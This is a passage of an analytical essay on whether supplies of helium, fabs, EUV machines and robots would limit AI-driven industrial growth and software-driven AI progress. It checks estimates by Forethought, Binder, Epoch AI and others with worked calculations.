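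If chipmakers' helium use kept growing, it would eventually exceed total production, and outbidding other buyers would no longer be enough. Without Qatar, last year's production would have been 127 million cubic metres, or 3.2 times what chipmakers use. If their use grew by 14% a year, the rate SEMI expects for advanced capacity, it would pass 127 million cubic metres after about nine years. If it doubled every year, it would pass that level in about 20 months. Even with Qatar's full production, chipmakers doubling their use every year would need the entire supply in a little over two years.

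New production could delay this, but most helium is a by-product of natural gas, so higher helium prices increase supply only slowly. Companies are looking for new sources in Minnesota and the American Southwest, but many are startups that have trouble raising money. The US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials in October, which may make government funding easier to get.

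Recycling could matter more. If a fab recovers 80% of its helium, it needs a fifth as much new helium per wafer, so the same supply is enough for five times as many wafers. At 98%, it would be enough for 50 times as many, which would allow almost six more years of annual doubling, or 30 years of growth at 14% a year. However, the 98% applies to gas that the recovery system has collected, and a fab also loses helium before collection. Growth on this scale would depend on how quickly chipmakers could build recovery systems into new fabs and add them to old ones.

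## Could robots that build factories and more robots remove the limits?

Fabs, mines and refineries take years to build partly because people have to build them, and companies can't make more electricians the way they make more machines. Robots that could do any physical job could build factories and work in them to make more robots, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides this process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and eventually extremely small machines build whatever their owners want. Forethought expects AI to take over physical work later than mental work, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. It also expects the takeover to be slower, because a company can run millions of copies of a program at once but would need years to make millions of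 robots.

### AI-directed workers

In the first stage, manual workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and give advice. AI would also plan the work of whole factories, and people whose office jobs had disappeared would move into manual work. Forethought multiplies the three gains:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

It rounds this to about ten times today's physical output and stresses that the numbers are uncertain.

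Tenfold seems much too high for the first few years, because the extra workers would need machines to work with. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, provide four times as much labour. If the machines and buildings stay the same, the CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 gives

1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5/1) = 1.6

The threefold gain from better-run firms also looks too large. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Damon Binder cites American data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. He assumes that AI could close only a third of this gap, since the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error. That would add roughly 15%, bringing the total to about 1.8 times today's output (1.6 × 1.15).

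The elasticity is a guess, and companies would buy more machines over time. Even so, leading chipmakers would probably gain less than most companies, because their fabs already run well with few workers.

### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Forethought's second stage requires a large group of factories that together make every part and machine for more such factories, but it doesn't require a robot that can build a copy of itself. Forethought estimates that this group could at first double in about a year with today's physical technology, although its appendix ends by giving a more cautious estimate of a "few years".

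The main estimate compares what American manufacturers produce with the capital they use. Forethought gives $2.6 billion of value added in 2022 (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) and $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions, because the whole US economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing is roughly a tenth of it. The slip doesn't affect the ratio:

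2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48

If manufacturers could turn all their value added into new factories and nothing wore out, their capital would grow at a continuous rate of 48% a year and double in ln 2 / 0.48 = 1.4 years. Forethought says about two years, apparently because it divides capital by annual value added (5.4 / 2.6), which leaves out what the new factories produce in the meantime. It then argues that AI control could make the doubling time two to four times shorter, bringing it to a year or less.

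Some equipment wears out. If 8% of all equipment needs replacing each year, growth falls to 40% and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. Factories also need power stations and mines, which the manufacturing figures don't include.

Building delays matter more. Suppose that new capital starts producing L years after someone makes it. The capital that starts work today then comes from the output of L years ago, when the economy had less capital. At a steady growth rate g, it had e^(−gL) times as much as now, so

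g = 0.48 × e^(−gL)

This has to be solved by trial and error. With a delay of one year, the answer is 0.34, because 0.48 × e^(−0.34) is also 0.34. The next table gives the resulting doubling times, including those for cases where AI makes the same capital two or four times as productive.

| Average delay | Doubling time with today's productivity | With twice the productivity | With four times |
|---|---|---|---|
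| None | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 3 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |

Doubling productivity halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by less than a third if the delay is three years. For a fab that takes three years to build and equip, the average delay is about 18 months, as with the mine in the earlier example. If all of industry had that average delay, it would double in 2.3 years at today's productivity.

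Forethought's other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises the estimate to one to two years because companies would have to build new factories very quickly, then lowers it to about one year because AI would also replace engineers and managers. Forethought puts less weight on this method, which seems right because even after a robot has paid for itself, there can't be another until a factory can make one, and each robot's work will be worth less when there are millions of them.

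Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three will take six months each and the three after that will take three months each. There would then be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years.

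Forethought thinks robots could eventually double in number within weeks or even days, as some animals can. Rats in good conditions double in about six weeks. Robots could multiply that fast only if building delays also became much shorter. To double every month with a one-year delay, industry would need capital about 70,000 times as productive as today's, because the stock of capital would grow 4,096-fold before a new machine started work. Very small machines might have short enough delays, but chip fabs don't resemble them.

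### Binder's input-output calculation

We can't tell from a ratio for manufacturing as a whole whether there would be enough steel or electricity for all the new factories. Binder tries to account for possible shortages with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings.

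The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. A tiny invented economy shows how this works. It makes only machines and metal:

- To make one machine a year, it needs one installed machine and 0.4 tonnes of metal.
- To make one tonne of metal a year, it needs two installed machines.

The economy therefore needs 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 machines for each machine it makes per year. If every new machine goes into expansion and none wears out, the economy grows by 1/1.8 = 56% a year and doubles in 1.25 years. If metal production needed four machines per tonne instead of two, growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. Some machines stand idle unless there are 0.8 machines making metal for each one making machines.

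Binder does the same calculation for 398 of the 402 industries, but allows for wear and adds two industries to replace human labour. One makes $30,000 robots, each of which does the work of about four people because it hardly ever stops. The other runs data centres, where each server has eight AI processors and replaces about 130 workers. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, already exists, but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017.

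The results below come from *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines run as much as in 2017 | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Machines run at "emergency" levels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Same, with building delays, poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Same, with part of the output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

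The claim that an automated economy could double every year therefore depends partly on running machines much harder than companies do now. Binder says the economy would double in well under two years even with building delays. He also says a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly, but this seems too optimistic. In his calculation using 2017 levels of machine use, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to just over two.

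Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth, because it produces a lot of housing, health care and consumer goods but comparatively few machine tools. Binder models the change year by year, keeping consumption at or above today's level and using energy production to measure the size of the economy. In the model, machinery output doubles within months, but energy output takes longer because power stations need so much capital. If half of GDP goes into investment and the average building delay is six months, energy output takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again. With investment at 30% of GDP and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

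Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because much of America's $50 trillion of fixed assets is housing and people still need most of the rest. Investing much more money at the start also helps less than one might expect, because a small automated sector that keeps doubling catches up fairly quickly. In a simpler version of the model, output doubles after about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into automated industry each year, and after about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

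### How the calculation treats chips

Averages over broad industries work well for products like steel, which many firms make in similar ways, but less well for chips. Binder's figures for equipment per dollar of output cover only about 70 broad industries, so a fab gets the same ratio as every other factory in its group, including those that need far less expensive equipment. The calculation also ignores trade, so it in effect treats the machines American fabs import, including EUV machines, as if American industry could make them by its usual methods.

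A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* argues that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replies that chips are a small part of total capital, and that industry can make up for long lead times by starting more production. This is a good answer for an economy that has already adapted to fast growth, but it doesn't explain how ASML, which plans to make about 30% more EUV machines a year, would reach that pace.

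Binder's treatment of delays has the same weakness. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he counts the time it takes to build a machine but not the time a buyer waits for earlier orders, because a backlog reflects a shortage of capacity. That makes sense if capacity keeps up with demand, but a chipmaker that orders an EUV machine today has to wait. Binder also starts with 90 days to make an advanced wafer, then cuts production times to a third for an automated economy. That would mean 30 days per wafer, compared with the 50 that Rapidus promises for ordinary orders.

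The number of chips robots need could still be manageable. By Binder's central estimate, replacing a billion workers would take 7.7 million servers, or about 62 million processors. At 45 working processors per wafer, that is 1.4 million wafers, or less than eight months of production on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines at 180,000 wafers a month, not counting memory and packaging. But the estimate depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible values vary by a factor of 10,000. If replacing each worker takes a hundred times as much computing, the same lines would need more than 60 years to make the processors.

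Assuming 2017 methods, by contrast, probably makes Binder's growth rates too low. Companies designed their factories around expensive human workers. If robots replaced those workers, companies could do without offices and drivers' cabs, and could bring back older methods that need more labour but less machinery. For instance, once robots make labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be a better investment than a modern mill with five.

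With several such changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This is more speculative than his first result. He could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with earlier decades, and there is no older way to make an advanced chip. The limits on how far companies could cut the cost and lifetime of equipment are estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

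### How fast companies could make robots

Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) look at whether factories could make that many. They assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out any help from the robots.

They estimate that companies made these numbers of robots in 2025:

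| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this projection very speculative, because doubling is easy when the starting number is tiny and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Growth is far slower for robotic arms, which have done useful factory work for decades.

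Production can speed up when a war creates an urgent need for a product. The study gives growth before and after several such shocks, which is enough to calculate the doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
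| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7 times | 16 months |

These cases show that output of a complicated product can double in less than a year, but not that a whole economy can grow that fast. The American government got its tanks and planes partly by converting car factories, and a country has only so many of those to convert. Building up the synthetic rubber industry took four years, even with a great deal of government money. The wartime figures are therefore better evidence for the first few years of robot production than for continued yearly doubling.

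New factories would cause the first delay. Denain and Rivière think Chinese companies with unlimited money could build a robot factory in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. Tesla started making trial cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

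The study estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet of factory space. Building that space would take about 40,000 workers, and running it would take 40,000 to 120,000. The floor-space estimate relies on an American company's plan to make 10,000 robots a year in a factory that now makes 150 to 500. However, it allows for the company missing its target by 40%, and the result is close to what car factories achieve.

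Parts are the other limit. Factories already make enough cameras, batteries and bearings for many times more robots. Precision reducers are the tightest part. These are sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them in its joints. The world makes about 3 million reducers a year of one common type, planetary reducers. At six per robot, that is enough for

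3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

if no other industry gets any. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which might cut the limit to about 170,000. But reducers don't need clean rooms or anything like the precision of chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped.

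In their scenario, robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. Producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 then seems clearly achievable, 5–10 million seems plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. If each robot does the work of four people, 10 million robots would add the equivalent of 40 million workers, or about 1% of the world's workforce. That is compatible with the early years of Binder's model. It also means robots would have little effect on the total labour supply before the 2030s, although a few industries could use them much sooner.

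### What robots can do now

Building fabs would take surprisingly few robots. By Blaschitz's figures, a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If a robot worked 8,000 hours a year and did as much per hour as a person, about 4,400 robots could in principle build one fab in a year. The 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 can't do this work, but if they could, they would be enough to build three or four fabs a year.

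Today's robots can't do this. Denain and Rivière write that, as of April 2026, most humanoids can do little useful work. Robotic arms weld and assemble in car and electronics factories, usually by repeating movements that an engineer has programmed. Four-legged robots inspect and patrol sites. On building sites, machines can survey the work, mark out floor plans and tie reinforcing bars, but people still fit nearly all the pipes and cables. A fab's machines need tens of thousands of pipe and cable connections, many in cramped spaces.

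Robots are becoming more flexible. Binder reports that the best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. They learn from recordings of people operating robots remotely. Large language models can also control robotic arms and fly drones, though they usually plan the actions while other software handles the detailed movements.

Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots today. These machines can do skilled work when a skilled person controls them, so better AI should be able to replace that person. The argument is strong for tasks that people already do remotely but weaker for construction. No one has yet built a fab by remote control, and construction workers constantly climb, feel whether a joint is tight and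 improvise when a part doesn't fit.

If robots could do all this, they would shorten fab projects considerably. The earlier estimate for a fab like Terafab was 41 months with AI planning, including 18 for construction and 14 for installing and qualifying machines. If robots halved both, the total would be 25 months. That may be too low, because the project would still have to wait for test wafers and EUV machines.

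### Work that resists automation

The most common objection is that robots won't be able to do everything, so the tasks left to humans will limit growth. Binder answers that only the tasks needed to make more machines matter, so an automated economy can double its factories even if AI can't replace doctors, lawyers and babysitters.

Binder also responds to the objection that some industrial tasks will still need people. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers who did the other 19 can move to that one, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. At one doubling a year, this takes about 4.3 years, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

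This works if the last task is something many people can learn, such as checking deliveries. If it is polishing mirrors for EUV machines, a former lorry driver may need years of training. Suppose only one displaced worker in ten can learn the job. For every 20 workers, the number doing it rises from 1 to 1 + 19/10 = 2.9, so production can grow only about threefold, a limit it reaches in a year and a half. Binder's argument is therefore much weaker for chips than for most other products.

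Tacit skill, which people have but can't easily write down, creates a similar problem. A technician may know from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail. An AI can't learn this from written manuals, but it might from recordings. Forethought's first stage would produce huge numbers of recordings if workers wore cameras and microphones. This approach could work well for common tasks, such as connecting pipes, since thousands of people do them every day. It may work less well for adjusting the optics of an EUV machine, because only a few people can do that and their employers have good reasons to keep the recordings secret.

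Even if companies can automate everything, they may be slow to do so. Binder thinks this would delay the explosion by only a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but would matter a lot for forecasts of chip production in the 2030s.

Vasco Grilo makes a more general objection in a note on Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He thinks Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but tells us very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He says that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that this may be right. A critic in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* doubts the growth figures even though he predicts an explosion in AI's intelligence. He says his growth forecasts differ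 from those of explosive-growth theorists by orders of magnitude.

### Whether governments would allow it

Governments could slow automated industry by refusing permits or restricting robots, but Binder thinks they couldn't stop its growth for long. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in the next state, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rivals. Forethought presents annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation.

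But Binder's calculation of four to eight months leaves out all the time that companies now spend on permits. Disputes like those over American chip plants and the Resolution copper deposit could still delay projects, because courts wouldn't decide faster even if robots built a mine in one year instead of three.

Competition could still lead governments to approve projects much faster, as Texas did with Terafab. It would have the most effect in industries that can move easily. A robot factory needs motors, gears and a large building, which many countries could provide. Advanced chipmaking depends on ASML, Zeiss and a few fabs, so the Dutch, German and Taiwanese governments could each delay its growth everywhere else.

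## What does slow hardware growth mean for the speed of AI progress?

Even if governments approve every factory quickly, robots probably won't add much to chip production before the 2030s. AI could still improve fast in the meantime, because developers can write software that gets more out of the chips they already have. How much they can improve AI without many more chips is one of the most disputed questions about AI progress.

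### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three ways in which better AI could help to produce still better AI. It calls them feedback loops.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds that this loop alone would keep accelerating | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and other software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Trillionfold |
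| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chipmaking machines | Many months to bring the technology into fabs and print chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more fabs, using robots | Years to build a fab | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The odds are the authors' own judgments, which they call very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

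A loop keeps accelerating if doubling its input more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. For software, Forethought cites an estimate that doubling research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Much of that range is below one, so a chance of about 50% that the software loop keeps accelerating seems fair. The past return on chip research is about five doublings, so the true figure could be much lower and still be above one. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in their design raises the return above one, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

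Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to accelerate, but it also has the longest delay. Even if each doubling took less time than the one before, robots could still add few chips for years.

Forethought gives a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would keep accelerating, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5% for the pair and 96.5% for all three. Forethought's estimates are lower, which suggests that it expects the loops to succeed or fail partly for the same reasons.

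It then describes three scenarios as fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate by themselves. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as robots build more fabs, until AI's computing power doubles within months. In the bumpy scenario, software progress alone brings a rapid thousandfold gain and then slows, so AI developers have to wait for hardware. In the rapid scenario, software brings a gain of a millionfold or more within months. The resulting AI then shortens hardware delays so much that chips start driving progress before software improvements run out.

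The rapid scenario depends most on cutting hardware delays that nobody has yet shortened much. By the earlier estimate, an American fab would take 41 months with AI planning and 51 without it. Far more capable AI might find quicker ways to make chips, but it would have to start with today's fabs and machines. In the bumpy scenario, the wait could easily last a year or more, since the first chips of a new design would take about 11 months from the idea even if AI did most of the design work.

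### More chips and better chips

Hardware growth hasn't been slow so far. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some of this growth comes from buying more chips and some from better ones, and Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power each dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in spending:

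2.5 / 1.49 = 1.7

Buyers therefore spend about 1.7 times as much each year as they did the year before. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, which probably grew more slowly because newer chips cost more. The two growth rates also cover slightly different periods.

The split between growth from more chips and growth from better chips changes a lot from year to year. From the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, the number of chips from Nvidia and Google grew about 2.5-fold, while the average computing power per chip rose by only 5%, according to Epoch AI. Better chips contributed more from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's quarterly data, spending rose 1.6-fold in that period, while computing power per dollar rose 1.8-fold, mainly because Nvidia's new Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The number of chips and the power of each chip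 can also grow at the same time. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The two kinds of growth multiply, so losing either one has a large effect. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled during the year, so chips sold in 2025 accounted for about 13 million. The table projects the total forward, assuming no chips wear out.

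| What keeps growing | Total after 2 years (million H100s) | Total after 5 years (million H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and computing power per dollar | 137 | 2,200 |
| Spending only | 80 | 430 |
| Computing power per dollar only | 69 | 280 |
| Neither | 47 | 87 |

If only spending keeps growing, total computing power after five years is a fifth of what it would be if chips also kept improving. If only the chips improve, it is about an eighth of that level. Even if neither happens, the total more than quadruples, because fabs keep adding as many chips every year as they did in 2025.

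The scenario in the top row is unlikely. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If that spending also grew 1.7-fold a year, it would pass a tenth of today's world output within five years. Wafer supply is also a constraint. SEMI expects advanced capacity to grow by only 14% a year, so production of AI chips can grow faster than that only by taking wafers from other products. If AI chips used a fifth of advanced wafers now, to take an illustrative share, and their wafer use grew 1.7-fold a year, they would need all of them in about four years.

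Counting H100s measures only how much arithmetic chips can do at their peak, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. By a measure that includes these, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while plain computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Better memory and networking can therefore partly make up for a shortage of processors.

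Leading AI companies may not feel a slowdown immediately, because they can take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than chip production. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power, the world would have to multiply its spending on chips by about 2.7 each year (4 / 1.49), which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

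### Why research needs chips

AI developers use most of their research computing for experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers train models with it and compare the results. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of its models, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, they would have to share the computing already available for experiments. People who think hardware limits software progress expect most of those researchers to spend their time waiting for results.

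Others reply that the extra researchers could get much more out of each experiment by catching mistakes before a test starts, stopping bad tests early and learning more from small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Some evidence suggests that AI can choose experiments well. Anthropic reports that, in April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

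Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a given test needs, but they make larger models useful too. If a new algorithm doubles what developers get from a chip, it doubles the useful size of their largest models, and the same chips can run no more tests at that size than before. Learning from small tests lets developers run more useful experiments, but this is a one-time gain. To keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones.

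### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu give two conflicting answers on how well researchers can substitute for computing power. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during the decade they studied, so they looked at how much more of it each company used per employee.

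The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 in the baseline model and −0.10 in the other model, which counts how many experiments a company can run at the size of its largest AI models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the −0.10 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An invented example shows how one set of facts can lead to both answers. Suppose that computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company starts using 100 times as much per researcher:

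elasticity = log 100 / log 10 = 2

Suppose also that the company's largest model now needs 100 times as much computing power. A full-size experiment then costs 10 times as much relative to wages (100 / 10), but each researcher still gets the same number of them. The company hasn't responded to the higher price, so the elasticity is zero. Which economic model is right depends on whether researchers need experiments near full size, which the two sides already disagree about.

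The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing power, which said that the company used a third as much for research as for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, and they admit that this amounts to assuming a constant number of full-size experiments. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that experiments used about nine times as much computing power as final training. The two sources may define these categories differently, and a wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the true ratio could easily have changed over ten years.

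The baseline result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. Another method lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but their model predicts different outcomes above and below 1. If the elasticity is above 1, software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually stops the acceleration, unless progress would have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Both later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper calls these findings inconclusive.

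Chips could also limit software because some algorithms work well only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power for training and C is the capability of the resulting AI:

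C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A above 10 has no effect until the developer gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they expected more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that work on the chips they had.

### How close software is to speeding itself up

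Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. This approach doesn't require knowing the elasticity. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

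Their condition multiplies three quantities. Algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points to the index. The remaining quantity is how much one extra point raises research productivity:

1 × 6.5 × gain per point > 1

To sustain acceleration, each point therefore has to raise productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did little to speed up its engineers' work. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, so AI isn't yet improving fast enough to sustain acceleration. A gain of 15% per point would have made the staff roughly ten times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think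 even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their estimate of the return to research also comes from years when companies were getting far more chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, AI agents would compete with experiments for computing power. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If that share went from 0.1% to 10%, experiments lost about a tenth of their chips. If it doubled three more times, to 80%, experiments would lose most of their chips.

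*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents another model of self-improving AI, but leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments. The model can help show when AIs could replace human researchers, but not whether those AIs would have enough chips.

Acceleration could also stop soon after it started. AI is best at improving software that it can test quickly, such as the code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already gets half of the possible performance, further work can at most double it. Software progress as a whole would then speed up for a while and slow down again, unless AI had also learned to improve the slower parts of research.

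### How much slower AI would improve

The same figures give a rough estimate of how slower hardware growth would affect AI progress. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, because developers use more and better chips and train for longer. Each 2.7-fold increase adds 6.5 points to the index, so fivefold growth adds 6.5 × ln 5 = 10.5 points a year. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms adds another 7.1 points.

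| Yearly growth in training computing power | Points from computing power | Points from algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, as in recent years | 10.5 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| 2.5-fold, as fast as chip sales | 6.0 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| 1.49-fold, from better chips alone | 2.6 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| None | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The index has actually risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so these totals are probably too high. They still suggest that AI would keep improving at perhaps half to three-quarters of its recent pace for some time after hardware growth slowed.

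The last row is the most doubtful, because it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without extra chips for experiments. If instead only the number of researchers keeps tripling every year, and they account for a third of research costs, research effort grows 3^(1/3)-fold, or 1.44-fold, a year. With a return of 1, algorithms eventually improve at the same rate, which adds only 2.4 points a year. On a fixed stock of chips, the index would therefore rise by between 2 and 7 points a year. AI agents could raise this by adding to research effort, and would raise it many times over in the software explosion that Forethought describes.

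### Who gains influence

If software can improve faster than hardware, influence goes to whoever already has the chips and the best algorithms, because nobody can build a rival stock of chips in a few months. This would favour the United States, where about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up, compared with about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. Forethought warns that power could become concentrated in one country or even one company.

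If a company's software doubled the productivity of its chips every month, a small lead would matter much more than it does now. A three-month lead would give the company eight times the effective computing power of its rival, compared with 26% more if computing power doubled only every nine months.

The companies that use AI chips don't always own them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning computing went to its cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Renting lets a developer expand quickly without building anything, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Cloud companies could gain a great deal of influence by choosing whom to rent to.

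Slow hardware growth would make this advantage last longer. In the projection above, the chips sold by the end of 2025 make up 15% of the total after two years if spending and chip performance both keep growing, and 43% if neither does.

If AI progress depends on better chips, countries in the chip supply chain would have more influence. Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could slow progress elsewhere by withholding chips, memory or EUV machines. Withholding them would take time to have an effect, because existing chips would keep running. It would matter a lot in the gradual scenario but might come too late to affect a software explosion lasting only months.

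If progress depends on building far more fabs, mines and power stations, Forethought expects influence to spread most widely. It thinks China and the Gulf states could then play a larger part, because they are willing and able to expand industry quickly, and that authoritarian countries might generally have an advantage. China has the strongest position in refining and builds fabs much faster than the United States. But it would start far behind in computing power, and it would still need machines for its new fabs. One of Huawei's AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

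Governments have to prepare for these possibilities before they know which one they face. Chips that a country buys now would be most valuable in a software explosion, while new fabs and power stations would matter more in the gradual scenario. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes about two years to build, so a government that waited for a software explosion to begin would probably not finish one in time.
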